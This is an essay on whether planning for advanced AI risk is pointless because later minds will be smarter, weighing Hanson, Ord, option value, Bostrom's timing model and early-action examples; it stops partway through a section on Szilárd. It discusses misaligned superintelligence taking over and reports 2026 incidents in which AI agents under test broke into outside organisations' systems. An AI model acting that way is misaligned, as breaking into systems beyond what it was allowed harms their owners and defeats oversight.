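# Whether it is pointless to plan for advanced AI risk now because future minds will be smarter

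## The argument for leaving AI risk to smarter minds

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than today's will cause a catastrophe. The systems might act against human interests on their own, or a small group might use them to seize power or build new weapons. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely this is and when to work on it. Some people accept that the danger may be real but argue that planning for it now is pointless, because whoever has to face it will know more and think better than people do today.

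People who worry about AI risk usually have in mind superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system is aligned if it reliably aims at what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it aims at something else, which it may pursue very competently. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave even as its developers intend. He added that the people who tell him not to worry have no method for reliably controlling current systems either.

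Deferral is deciding not to work on a problem now, expecting that someone will work on it later. It becomes delegation when a particular successor receives the task, as when a company plans to have an AI system do its safety research. Neglect is not working on the problem and having no expectation about who will. The three can look identical while nobody is working on the problem. To tell them apart, one has to ask the person who is waiting who the successor is and why that successor would act. Without those answers, "Our grandchildren will sort it out" could be either deferral or neglect.

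### The four premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Later minds will understand the problem better, so work done then achieves more.
2. Waiting loses nothing essential.
3. The later minds will be able to do the work, and willing to do it in our interest.
4. Someone will notice when the time has come, and will act.

Therefore planning now is pointless.

The claim about better understanding is the easiest of the four to believe, and it is usually the only one people state. An engineer in 1900 who wanted to make nuclear reactors safe would have lacked the concept of fission. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for waiting, partly for this reason, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes AI risk very seriously, accepts the point for a large class of questions. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*,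 Bostrom treats a discovery as moving the arrival of information to an earlier date. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, the earlier date matters little, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them. But he thinks the date matters a lot for AI safety, so he can grant that later minds will be better and still reject the conclusion that planning now is pointless.

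The claim that waiting loses nothing essential is very broad. It has to hold for technical knowledge, laws, institutions, trained people and who is in charge when the technology arrives, and one important exception would make it false. The claim that later minds will be able and willing makes two separate assumptions, since a brilliant successor may have other priorities and a devoted one may lack the ability. The last premise is that someone will recognize when it is time to hand over the work, without which even an able and willing successor would be no help.

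The argument works only if all four premises are true, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent (they are not quite). The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent.

### Who the future minds might be

"Future minds" can mean ourselves with more knowledge, later generations, enhanced humans, or AI systems. The argument's premises fit some of these better than others.

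If the future minds are ourselves a few years on, we will understand more, but only to a limited extent. Steven Byrnes, in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, discusses safety work that people do in the last moments before, or even after, they have AI that could get irreversibly out of control. He grants that these researchers will be better placed in some ways, because they will know more about how such systems work and will probably have test results from early versions. They won't be any cleverer, though. There is little doubt that they will be willing to do the work, since they are the same people with the same stake in the outcome. Whoever puts off the work also has to notice when to start it, so no one has to hand the task over to someone else.

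Later generations would inherit more science and better tools, and they would have good reason to make an effort because their own lives would be at stake. Whether we can wait for them depends almost entirely on when superintelligence arrives. If it is a century away, a later generation will be there to take the problem on, but if it is five years away, leaving it to our descendants means in practice that the people working now will handle it in a hurry.

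Enhanced humans are people made more intelligent by a biological or technical intervention. If enhancement works, they would understand the problem better than we do while remaining human, which makes it easier to expect good will from them. But they do not exist yet, and AI may well come first. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay hostile to the AI safety movement, attributes to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky a plan to wait indefinitely for breakthroughs in human intelligence enhancement. The essay discusses this plan as part of the case for slowing or halting AI development. The two go together because anyone relying on enhanced humans needs AI development to stop or slow in the meantime, and that requires planning now.

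The claim that future minds will understand the problem better is strongest when those minds are AI systems, since a superintelligence would understand it better by definition. But a superintelligence would do the work in our interest only if it were aligned, and how to align it is the unsolved part of the problem, so the claim that future minds will be willing to help is weakest here. The wait for such help might be short, but the danger might arrive at the same time, possibly from the same system.

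So the future minds that would understand the most are also the ones we can least count on to cooperate. The argument can seem stronger than it is if one thinks of superintelligence when judging whether later minds will be smarter, but of well-meaning future colleagues when judging whether they will help. For a fair test, all four premises must refer to the same kind of successor.

### Mars, distance and ignorance

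Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark in this area. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that crowding and pollution might be a pressing issue on a colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, and people would have to deal with it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He made the same comparison in a written answer that HuffPost carried as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

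Ng relied mostly on two reasons that don't depend on future minds being smarter, though people often take his remark as a statement of that argument. The first was that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off. The second was that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas," and he did not know how to work productively on something so remote. He mentioned future minds only as the Martians who will deal with their own pollution, and he did not claim that they will be better at it than we are.

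AI has advanced a lot since then. The best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By March 2025, the best models outscored PhD-level experts on hard science questions, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. In a podcast with Tom Reed in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He may be wrong, but a comparison that relied on a gap of centuries needs other support if the gap could be a few years.

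Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a more precise version of the argument from distance. He surveyed experts on when superintelligence would arrive, with "more than 25 years" as one of the answers, and then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon." MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, asked whether people should ignore a catastrophe merely because most experts put it more than 25 years away. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), read Ng's remark as an argument of this type and answered that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive.

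Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas large scientific and technical resources already go into making AI more capable. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what it would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* found Ng's view "somewhat reasonable" for technical work, but argued that overpopulation on Mars would show clear signs, while the point at which technical work on AI becomes feasible may not be obvious and may come too late to do anything. I think this is the more serious flaw, because the Mars comparison works only if someone notices the problem in time.

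The argument from ignorance turns up in debates about regulation. Bengio reports hearing that human-level AI needs no regulation because it does not exist yet and nobody can know what it will look like. This argument lends some support to the claim that later work achieves more, but it does not depend on future minds being smarter. If it were right, early work would be useless, and people of ordinary ability should start once the facts were known.

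Different evidence would count against each of these arguments. A credible forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon undermines the argument from distance, and one clear case of useful early research undermines the argument from ignorance. Neither necessarily undermines the argument from smarter minds. If those minds are AI systems, an early arrival may even seem to strengthen the argument, because they could help sooner.

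### The two-sided version

For that reason, the version of the argument now common among people who expect superintelligence soon is quite different from Ng's. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it out in order to answer it. The sceptic argues that many of the challenges advanced AI might bring will arise only after superintelligence exists. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and preparation for anything else will have been irrelevant. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems, and preparation will have been unnecessary. The sceptic concludes that there is no need to prepare now for anything except alignment.

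The remaining problems are large, and include attempts by whoever controls the technology to take power, new weapons, the legal standing of digital beings that might have moral claims, and the division of resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some of these problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence, and that some chances to deal with them will have passed by then.

Some people sincerely hold the two-sided view. A commenter on *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026), a forum essay about these leftover problems, wrote that a superintelligence will probably solve them if people solve the big alignment problem, and that nothing can be done about them if it comes out badly misaligned. The commenter used a demanding definition of alignment, under which a superintelligence that acts on its own must have adequate values. Someone replied that "alignment"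 can mean either a system that works out ethics and then behaves ethically or one that does what people want, and claimed that approximately nobody is working on the first. A system of the second kind will take on the leftover problems only if the people in control want it to.

This version of the argument exempts alignment work. It has to, because both of its halves take the outcome of alignment as given, and alignment work might change that outcome. Its defenders cannot extend it to alignment by saying that aligned superintelligence will solve the problem, since that assumes alignment will succeed. To defer alignment as well, they would need a different successor, such as an AI system short of superintelligence that people can already trust to do safety research. Delegating alignment to such a system needs its own defence.

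### Pointless, or only less valuable

The claim that later minds will understand more shows at most that work on AI risk is less valuable now than it will be later, however large the gap. Work is pointless now only if it would make no difference to how things turn out. If an hour of safety research today achieves a tenth of what an hour will achieve in 2030, today's hour still achieves something.

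The conclusion that planning now is pointless also requires the premise that later work will make earlier work redundant. That is sometimes true. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching by hand for new drugs when AI may soon dramatically speed up drug discovery. The early effort matters until the AI arrives, but later discoveries then far outweigh it.

Ng's statements vary in strength. His phrase "not productive" in the 2015 interview comes close to "pointless." In the written answer he went further and said that fears of evil AI were already leading policy makers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom." But Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying at a conference that March that he had no objection to other people starting committees to study the matter, as long as he did not have to sit on one. That remark is compatible with thinking the work is worth someone's time.

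Even if today's safety research is less valuable than later research, this also has fewer practical consequences than it seems to. Byrnes considers the proposal to move resources from today's less productive research to the more productive research of the endgame. Money can be saved for later, but researchers' working time mostly can't be set aside. In response to a related argument, for hurrying towards the endgame, Byrnes compares that course to having all the safety researchers hibernate for some years and then go back to work. He calls this strictly worse than having them work through those years and carry on afterwards. He thinks the right plan is obviously to do some work now and some later.

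People can also give up direct work on a solution without giving up on planning. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, research will not solve the problems left after alignment in time. The essay considers leaving them to human-level AI assistants or to a superintelligence that people have steered towards solving them, but on balance favors a pause in AI development. People alive now would need to prepare for any of these courses. Leaving the problems to later minds also assumes that those minds will be willing to help and that someone will notice when to call on them, and neither is likely unless people arrange for it now.

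## When work done later is worth more

An hour of work or a dollar can achieve more later, even if nobody becomes smarter. Robin Hanson has argued for waiting to work on AI risk, and his premises are ordinary ones about technology and money that don't assume superhuman successors.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a future where AI spreads much as energy and transport technology did. Many competing firms sell systems of similar ability, the systems improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they turn up. Losing control of an AI would then be a familiar kind of problem. If a taxi firm uses an AI to schedule its cars and the AI stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will notice quickly and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its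 supplies. But owners already face that risk with human managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards mostly work. Where bystanders might get hurt, as with cars and planes, he would rely on liability insurance.

He concludes that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that such knowledge isn't available far in advance. He adds that money invested now will grow and pay for far more analysis later than it would today, and that the later analysts will know what kind of system they are studying.

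Hanson says he would change his mind if progress in AI were unusually lumpy, so that a few insights could carry one team far past everyone else, because there might then be no time to learn from ordinary failures. The extreme case is "foom", in which a single AI system with a small team behind it improves within hours to months until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias he called foom the main reason for society at large to worry about AI risk so early. The only other reason he recognised was a desire for the present generation to control all future ones, which he thought very hard to achieve and not obviously worth it. He finds foom implausible because breakthroughs that look large within a narrow technology tend to average out over a broad one, and thinking is a very broad category. He still expects the builders of AI systems to look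 after their own products. In discussion he has also accepted that a few people should monitor any problem that will eventually need work, so that they can warn everyone else.

The argument for investing money now and spending it later depends heavily on how long the wait is. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, savings double in about 23 years but grow by only 16 per cent in five. In 2017 Hanson wrote about innovations that might be many decades or centuries away, but if Geoffrey Irving is right that superintelligence is two to three years off, investing the money first gains almost nothing. Money may also be the wrong thing to save. Clear warning signs would probably bring in plenty of new funding, and the shortage would then be of people who know how to use it. As Byrnes pointed out, their working time mostly can't be saved up.

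Hanson argues that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, however late they arrive. That is true of some problems. If a single insight would be enough and any small team might have it, a hundred teams searching at once have a much better chance than one. But fifty mediocre physicists could not have done Einstein's work, and general relativity would not have been found fifty times as fast if there had been fifty Einsteins. Nobody knows how much of alignment is like general relativity in this respect.

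The claim about detail is stronger, but it justifies waiting only until the detail exists. Hanson objected to planning far in advance of seeing how AI systems do concrete tasks where loss of control matters. Companies now sell AI systems that do many concrete tasks, and researchers can examine how those systems work internally. By Hanson's reasoning, research on control is now starting to become worthwhile, at least for systems like today's. It is harder to say how much of that research will apply to a superintelligence.

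Critics have also questioned whether a low probability of foom, a sudden jump in AI capability, makes early work a waste. Suppose a sudden jump and a gradual path are equally likely, and that warning signs on the gradual path would bring ten times as much funding. Today's money would then probably do more good preparing for the sudden jump, since nobody would have time to fund that later. The same reasoning can hold even if foom is much less likely, depending on how much the preparation could achieve. On a gradual path, AI systems could still displace people irreversibly over some years.

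### Ord's five factors

Hanson mostly treats work on AI risk as a single activity. The philosopher Toby Ord divided it up in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord identified one factor that makes later work on them more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable.

The factor in favour of waiting is nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the most important risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she left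 herself more exposed to bad luck than she needed to be.

Ord adds that people may later build tools that make the work easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of drug discovery shows how large this effect could be. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory finds one useful drug a year by hand, and that in ten years AI tools will let it find fifty a year. It could then match the whole decade's work in about ten weeks. Patients can still benefit from the early drugs during that decade. Safety research aimed at a system nobody has built doesn't help anyone in the meantime, so its value depends much more on whether later researchers can build on it. Research that makes current systems safer is closer to the drug case, since people use those systems now.

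Course setting, by contrast, is worth more when done early. If people are training specialists for the wrong risk, the mistake grows every year, so correcting it early saves more. Early work is also worth more for self-improvement, which means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it than one who takes it at the end. Similarly, the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

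Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord notes that money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thinks recruiting can do far better for a while, and that an early hour spent building a movement could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. The growth levels off once the most interested people have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart, so he doesn't recommend growth regardless of these risks.

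The last factor is serial depth. Research may have stages that must be done in order, just as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If a safety method needs five such stages of two years each, it takes ten years however many people work on it. Ord felt least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he could not say how to weigh an early start against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

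Ord concluded from these considerations that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth at first and leave most direct work until later. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while labour spent then on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are comparisons with later research, the best use of an early hour is worth more than a hundred times the worst. Ord offered these figures as plausible guesses and did not derive them from a model. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject, or gives a new movement something concrete to point to.

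Ord's dates are now outdated. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, which is plenty of time for recruits to train and recruit others. On a forecast like Irving's, someone who begins a doctorate now may finish after superintelligence has arrived. The four factors that favour early work still exist, but growth and self-improvement have much less time to produce benefits. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because some of the relevant systems are now close enough to study. If timelines are short, Ord's reasoning favours much more direct work today than it did in 2014. He returned in a later essay to the problem of how to plan when the date is uncertain.

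There is little evidence about whether his advice was right for the decade it covered. Twelve years later, a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, asked readers whether the movement should have put more into funding, influence, general expertise and community. One reader's impression was that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other demands had repeatedly drained good sources of growth.

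### Option value

Economists have a more exact account of when a choice is worth keeping open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to clear a forest, where one option is irreversible and people may learn more about its consequences later. The value of keeping such a choice open until more is known is called its option value. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from another idea with the same name.

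The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. Preserving it for two periods is worth 320 if the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. To complete the example, suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

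A government that has to commit itself immediately compares 200 for clearing with an average of 190 for preserving, and clears the forest. If it can wait and find out what the forest holds, it will preserve in the good case for 320 and clear in the bad case for 140, which averages 230. Waiting now wins. The option value is the difference between 230 and the 190 that the government could expect if it held off but learned nothing. In general, for the values P of preserving and D of clearing later, it is

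E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E stands for an average over the possible outcomes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this is never negative, because choosing after one knows the outcome is at least as good as choosing on the average. He also stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. Without learning, the government in the example would do better to clear the forest today.

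Irreversibility can also be a reason to act at once. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) considers pollution policy, where the effects of both acting and waiting may be irreversible. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment that later proves unnecessary, which is a reason to wait for better information. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and may permanently damage ecosystems, so in some cases it is better to act before the information is complete.

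In Pindyck's basic model, the cost of the policy is entirely sunk, so uncertainty raises the level of harm that justifies action by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above one that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 3, the harm must be one and a half times what an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would require. Pindyck also reports Charles Kolstad's result that, for pollution that never disperses, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if the policy has no sunk costs. If the policy does have sunk costs, uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution at the start.

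This theory supports waiting to plan for AI less than one might expect. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the irreversible project is clearing the land. The closest counterpart in AI is launching a superintelligence, so the value of keeping options open is mainly a reason to postpone the launch. Safety research is more like surveying the forest, since it uses money and takes up some people's careers but rarely commits society to anything. Waiting for information makes more sense for a law that fixes technical standards for systems nobody has built, because such a law could be both wrong and hard to repeal.

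In the two-period model, information arrives on its own at the start of the second period. Some knowledge about AI does reach safety researchers this way, since companies build more capable systems whether or not anyone studies their dangers. But somebody has to run experiments to learn whether a particular training method produces a system that conceals its aims.

### The wait calculation

Even when later attempts are certain to be better, it may be best to wait only for a limited time. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, considers a probe travelling at 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times as fast as the New Horizons probe to Pluto. It would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away, and faster ships launched later would overtake it on the way. In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy called this an incentive trap, because people who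 expect a faster ship always have a reason to put off leaving. He showed that there is still a best time to leave.

If the speed of travel doubles every century, a ship that leaves t years from now will arrive after

t + 12,000 × 2^(−t/100) years.

Each year of waiting shortens the journey by about 0.7 per cent. At first that saves more than 80 years of travel, so waiting is well worthwhile. Once the journey has fallen to about 144 years, another year of waiting saves only one year of travel, and after that it saves less. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own figures for overall growth of 1.4 per cent a year, which are a departure in about 635 years and a journey of 145, or 780 years in total. These figures fit a speed that grows at about half that rate. In a variant that Centauri Dreams quotes, the ship leaves after 690 years and travels for 100, so it arrives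 ten years later despite being faster.

Kennedy thought it irrational to keep waiting for a breakthrough beyond the known rate of growth, though he added that an earlier departure might turn out to be better if growth changed. His calculation also assumes that the rate of growth doesn't depend on who waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams questioned this assumption with an example from computing. In 1982 the reader had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later do it in less than two hours, but the reader had learned something by writing and testing the program. And if everybody put off buying computers until better ones came out, the sales that pay for better ones would collapse and progress would stop. Likewise, a safety researcher can wait for the rest of the field to make the work easier only if the rest of the field keeps working.

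Safety research also differs from starship travel in ways that favour starting early. A ship keeps the speed it had when it left, so leaving too soon can mean arriving late. Researchers can adopt better tools halfway through a project, so if they start now, they need not finish any later than if they had started in 2030, although their early work may be wasted. The incentive trap is a greater danger for spending that ties people to today's technology, such as a large purchase of specialised equipment. Delay also matters more, because a safety method is useless if it arrives after a catastrophe, while Barnard's Star will still be there for a late ship.

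### Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to AI in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which examines when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. Its assumptions about how fast safety research reduces the risk are directly relevant to whether later work is worth more, although the paper doesn't address when to do that research.

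In the simplest version with a choice of date, people die at the present rate until the launch, so every year of delay has a cost. A successful launch would reduce death rates to those of healthy twenty-year-olds. Safety work meanwhile lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

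With Bostrom's death rates and an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about nine years if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If it halves the risk each year, the wait is about four years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the deaths during a wait outweigh the reduction in risk, so waiting isn't worthwhile. These results depend on counting only existing people. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept much longer delays to lower the risk of extinction.

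A more elaborate version lets the speed of safety work change over time. Before the dangerous kind of system exists, researchers can study only its precursors and their own theories, and Bostrom assumes that they make moderate progress. Once the system has been built but not generally released, they can probe it directly and perhaps use it in the research. He expects a "safety windfall" then, with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. As the easier problems run out, progress falls back to roughly its earlier rate for several years and eventually becomes very slow.

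On these assumptions, extra time improves safety the most just after the system exists and before its release. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years at that stage. In some, it is even better to hurry through the earlier period so that these safety gains come sooner.

This is good support for the claim that later work achieves more per hour, but Bostrom's model assumes the windfall, for sensible reasons, and nobody has measured it. The windfall also depends on somebody pausing. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months, and a company that has to release its system almost at once would miss most of the benefit. Early research still has value in his model, because the moderate progress he assumes before the system exists lowers the risk at the start of the final stage.

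### Splitting the effort

The case for waiting can be very strong. Suppose, for illustration, that later work is ten times as productive as work today, which matches the upper end of Ord's guess for early research, and let q be the chance that later turns out to be too late. If someone has to use all their resources either now or later, the expected result is 1 from acting now and 10(1 − q) from waiting, so waiting is better whenever q is below 0.9. Even with an 80 per cent chance of missing the deadline, waiting would be worth twice as much on average.

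This calculation assumes that the hundredth researcher achieves as much as the first. Usually the first few people take the easiest and most useful tasks. One way to allow for this is to let results grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort achieves twice as much. If x is the share of effort spent now, the task is to maximise

√x + (1 − q) × √(10(1 − x)).

At the best split, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing, so x = 1/(1 + 10(1 − q)²).

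| Chance that later is too late (q) | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 91% |

At q = 0.3, the best plan is to spend about 17 per cent now and save the rest. Its value under the formula is 2.43, compared with 2.21 for saving everything and 1 for spending everything now. Saving everything is therefore a fairly small mistake, and a much smaller one than spending everything now.

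Under this formula, the best plan always includes some early work, whatever the other numbers are, because a square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. That result follows from the choice of a square root, so it isn't a discovery about AI.

With a different curve, the best share for early work could be zero. This happens if even the first hour of early work achieves less than the last hour of later work it replaces, which at q = 0.3 means a return below about 1.1 in the same units. The return might be that low if today's systems were too unlike the dangerous ones for anyone to learn anything useful from them, or if later researchers had to repeat all the early work. The best share could also be zero if early work needed a lot of setup before it produced any results.

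The formula also treats early and late work as separate tasks, each with its own easy parts. If they are the same task, early hours only add to a total that later researchers can increase ten times as fast. The best early share at q = 0.3 then drops from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent, and it reaches zero if there is no chance of being too late. The case for early work is therefore strongest for things that later researchers could not do themselves.

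## What is lost by waiting

Even if researchers in 2035 can do in a month what takes today's researchers a year, waiting until then would leave people without any results they need sooner. Waiting therefore loses nothing essential only if no essential work is needed before then.

### Answers that keep and answers needed by a date

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke about the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. As a reader recalls it in *Superintelligence 29*, the medal shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't. Someone else would probably have proved the winner's theorem some years later. For the same reason, Bostrom would leave much of philosophy to more competent successors and use the time to make it more likely that those successors will exist.

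A method for detecting whether an AI system conceals its aims must be ready before such a system takes control, whereas a proof about prime numbers can wait until 2060.

Whether a question can wait doesn't depend on its academic subject. Another reader in the group objected that the hardest questions in Bostrom's book are philosophical ones about value, and that philosophy lags badly behind the sciences. If developers have to decide what a superintelligence should aim at before they launch it, some ethical questions must be answered by then. Developers might instead build a system that leaves those questions open, but they would need to know how to do that before launch.

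Waiting can delay a measure or make it impossible. Every measure has a lead time, which is how long it takes to work once someone decides to begin, so starting late on a measure with a long lead time means getting it late. Some measures also have a closing window, a period after which they are no longer possible.

### When a problem can't wait for aligned superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything except alignment can be left for later. They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions speed up much less. At ten times the usual pace, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would arrive after fifty years' worth of new technology, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part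 in the crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

Some problems will arise before AI systems can help with them. AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption competently. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with help from people who already hold some power.

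Precedents can end the chance to shape how a problem is governed long before the problem becomes serious. Countries are now forming norms on autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Other measures take a long time, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. Officials need years to learn enough to make good decisions about AI, and their beliefs may not change fast enough once progress accelerates. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so anyone who wants more responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to act well before then.

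Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Without a deal, the winner takes everything, and each country expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the winner must give the loser 20 per cent, each expects 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both should sign. After the race, the winner has no reason to agree, because sharing would reduce its value from 1 to about 0.89.

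The winner would have the same reason to break a deal it had already signed. The deal is therefore only useful if someone can enforce it against a country with superintelligence, and it isn't obvious how. The example also assumes that each extra unit of resources matters less than the last. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would expect 0.5 with or without the deal, so it would gain nothing by signing. The domestic version looks more practical. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop a single person or tiny group from taking complete control of the government, but people will resist those rules once they know they stand to gain such control.

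Early work can also affect whether superintelligence will be available and useful to the people who plan to defer to it. If researchers collect good data and define their questions clearly, AI might help with a problem some months sooner, which could be enough to get ahead of it. Governments can remove procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or challenges him, and whether it will help him pursue his own interests at public expense. People can also press for wide access to AI advice, except on subjects such as bioweapon design.

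MacAskill and Moorhouse still leave some work for later. They see limited value in searching for drug candidates by hand, or in preparing now for nanotechnology and technology that reshapes human preferences, since these two technologies will probably come late. But they want a few people to develop expertise in both, because they could affect other problems.

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on the measure. A programme to train government inspectors to examine advanced AI systems, for example, has a long lead time, so it should start now. AI tools may eventually do much of the inspecting, but someone will have to judge whether those tools are trustworthy, so the training should cover more than the details of today's systems.

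A law that requires military AI systems to refuse orders to overthrow the constitution is even more urgent. The danger could arise before superintelligence, and the people who might give such orders don't yet know that the law would stop them. Legislators might write it badly, but they can amend it.

A formula for dividing up other star systems can wait, because nobody can reach them yet and later people will know much more about what is there and who should have a claim. But it can wait only until someone starts taking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being. That agreement would need attention well before the formula, because its purpose is to leave time to work the formula out.

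These conditions identify work that has to be done early or not at all. Starting early doesn't guarantee success, and some of the work may be beyond anyone's ability.

### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

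At least one kind of AI safety problem arose before there were smarter successors to solve it. They might have found a better way to confine these agents, but people had to use the methods they had. In Anthropic's case at least, a more careful configuration would have helped, and that didn't require a superhuman mind.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about larger risks. Neither was a catastrophe, and the companies could investigate and change their procedures, which is roughly how Hanson expects people to handle most AI problems. Breaking into an outside system during a test doesn't show that a more capable agent would try to take power, or that nobody would see the attempt coming. But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and remain in control, and nobody knows how much more capable agents can become before people can no longer recover from their failures.

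### Szilárd and nuclear secrecy

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, began trying to control nuclear weapons about eleven years before anyone had one. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilárd began to wonder in 1933 how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if one particle could make a nucleus give off two more, the process might multiply into a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports that the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936.

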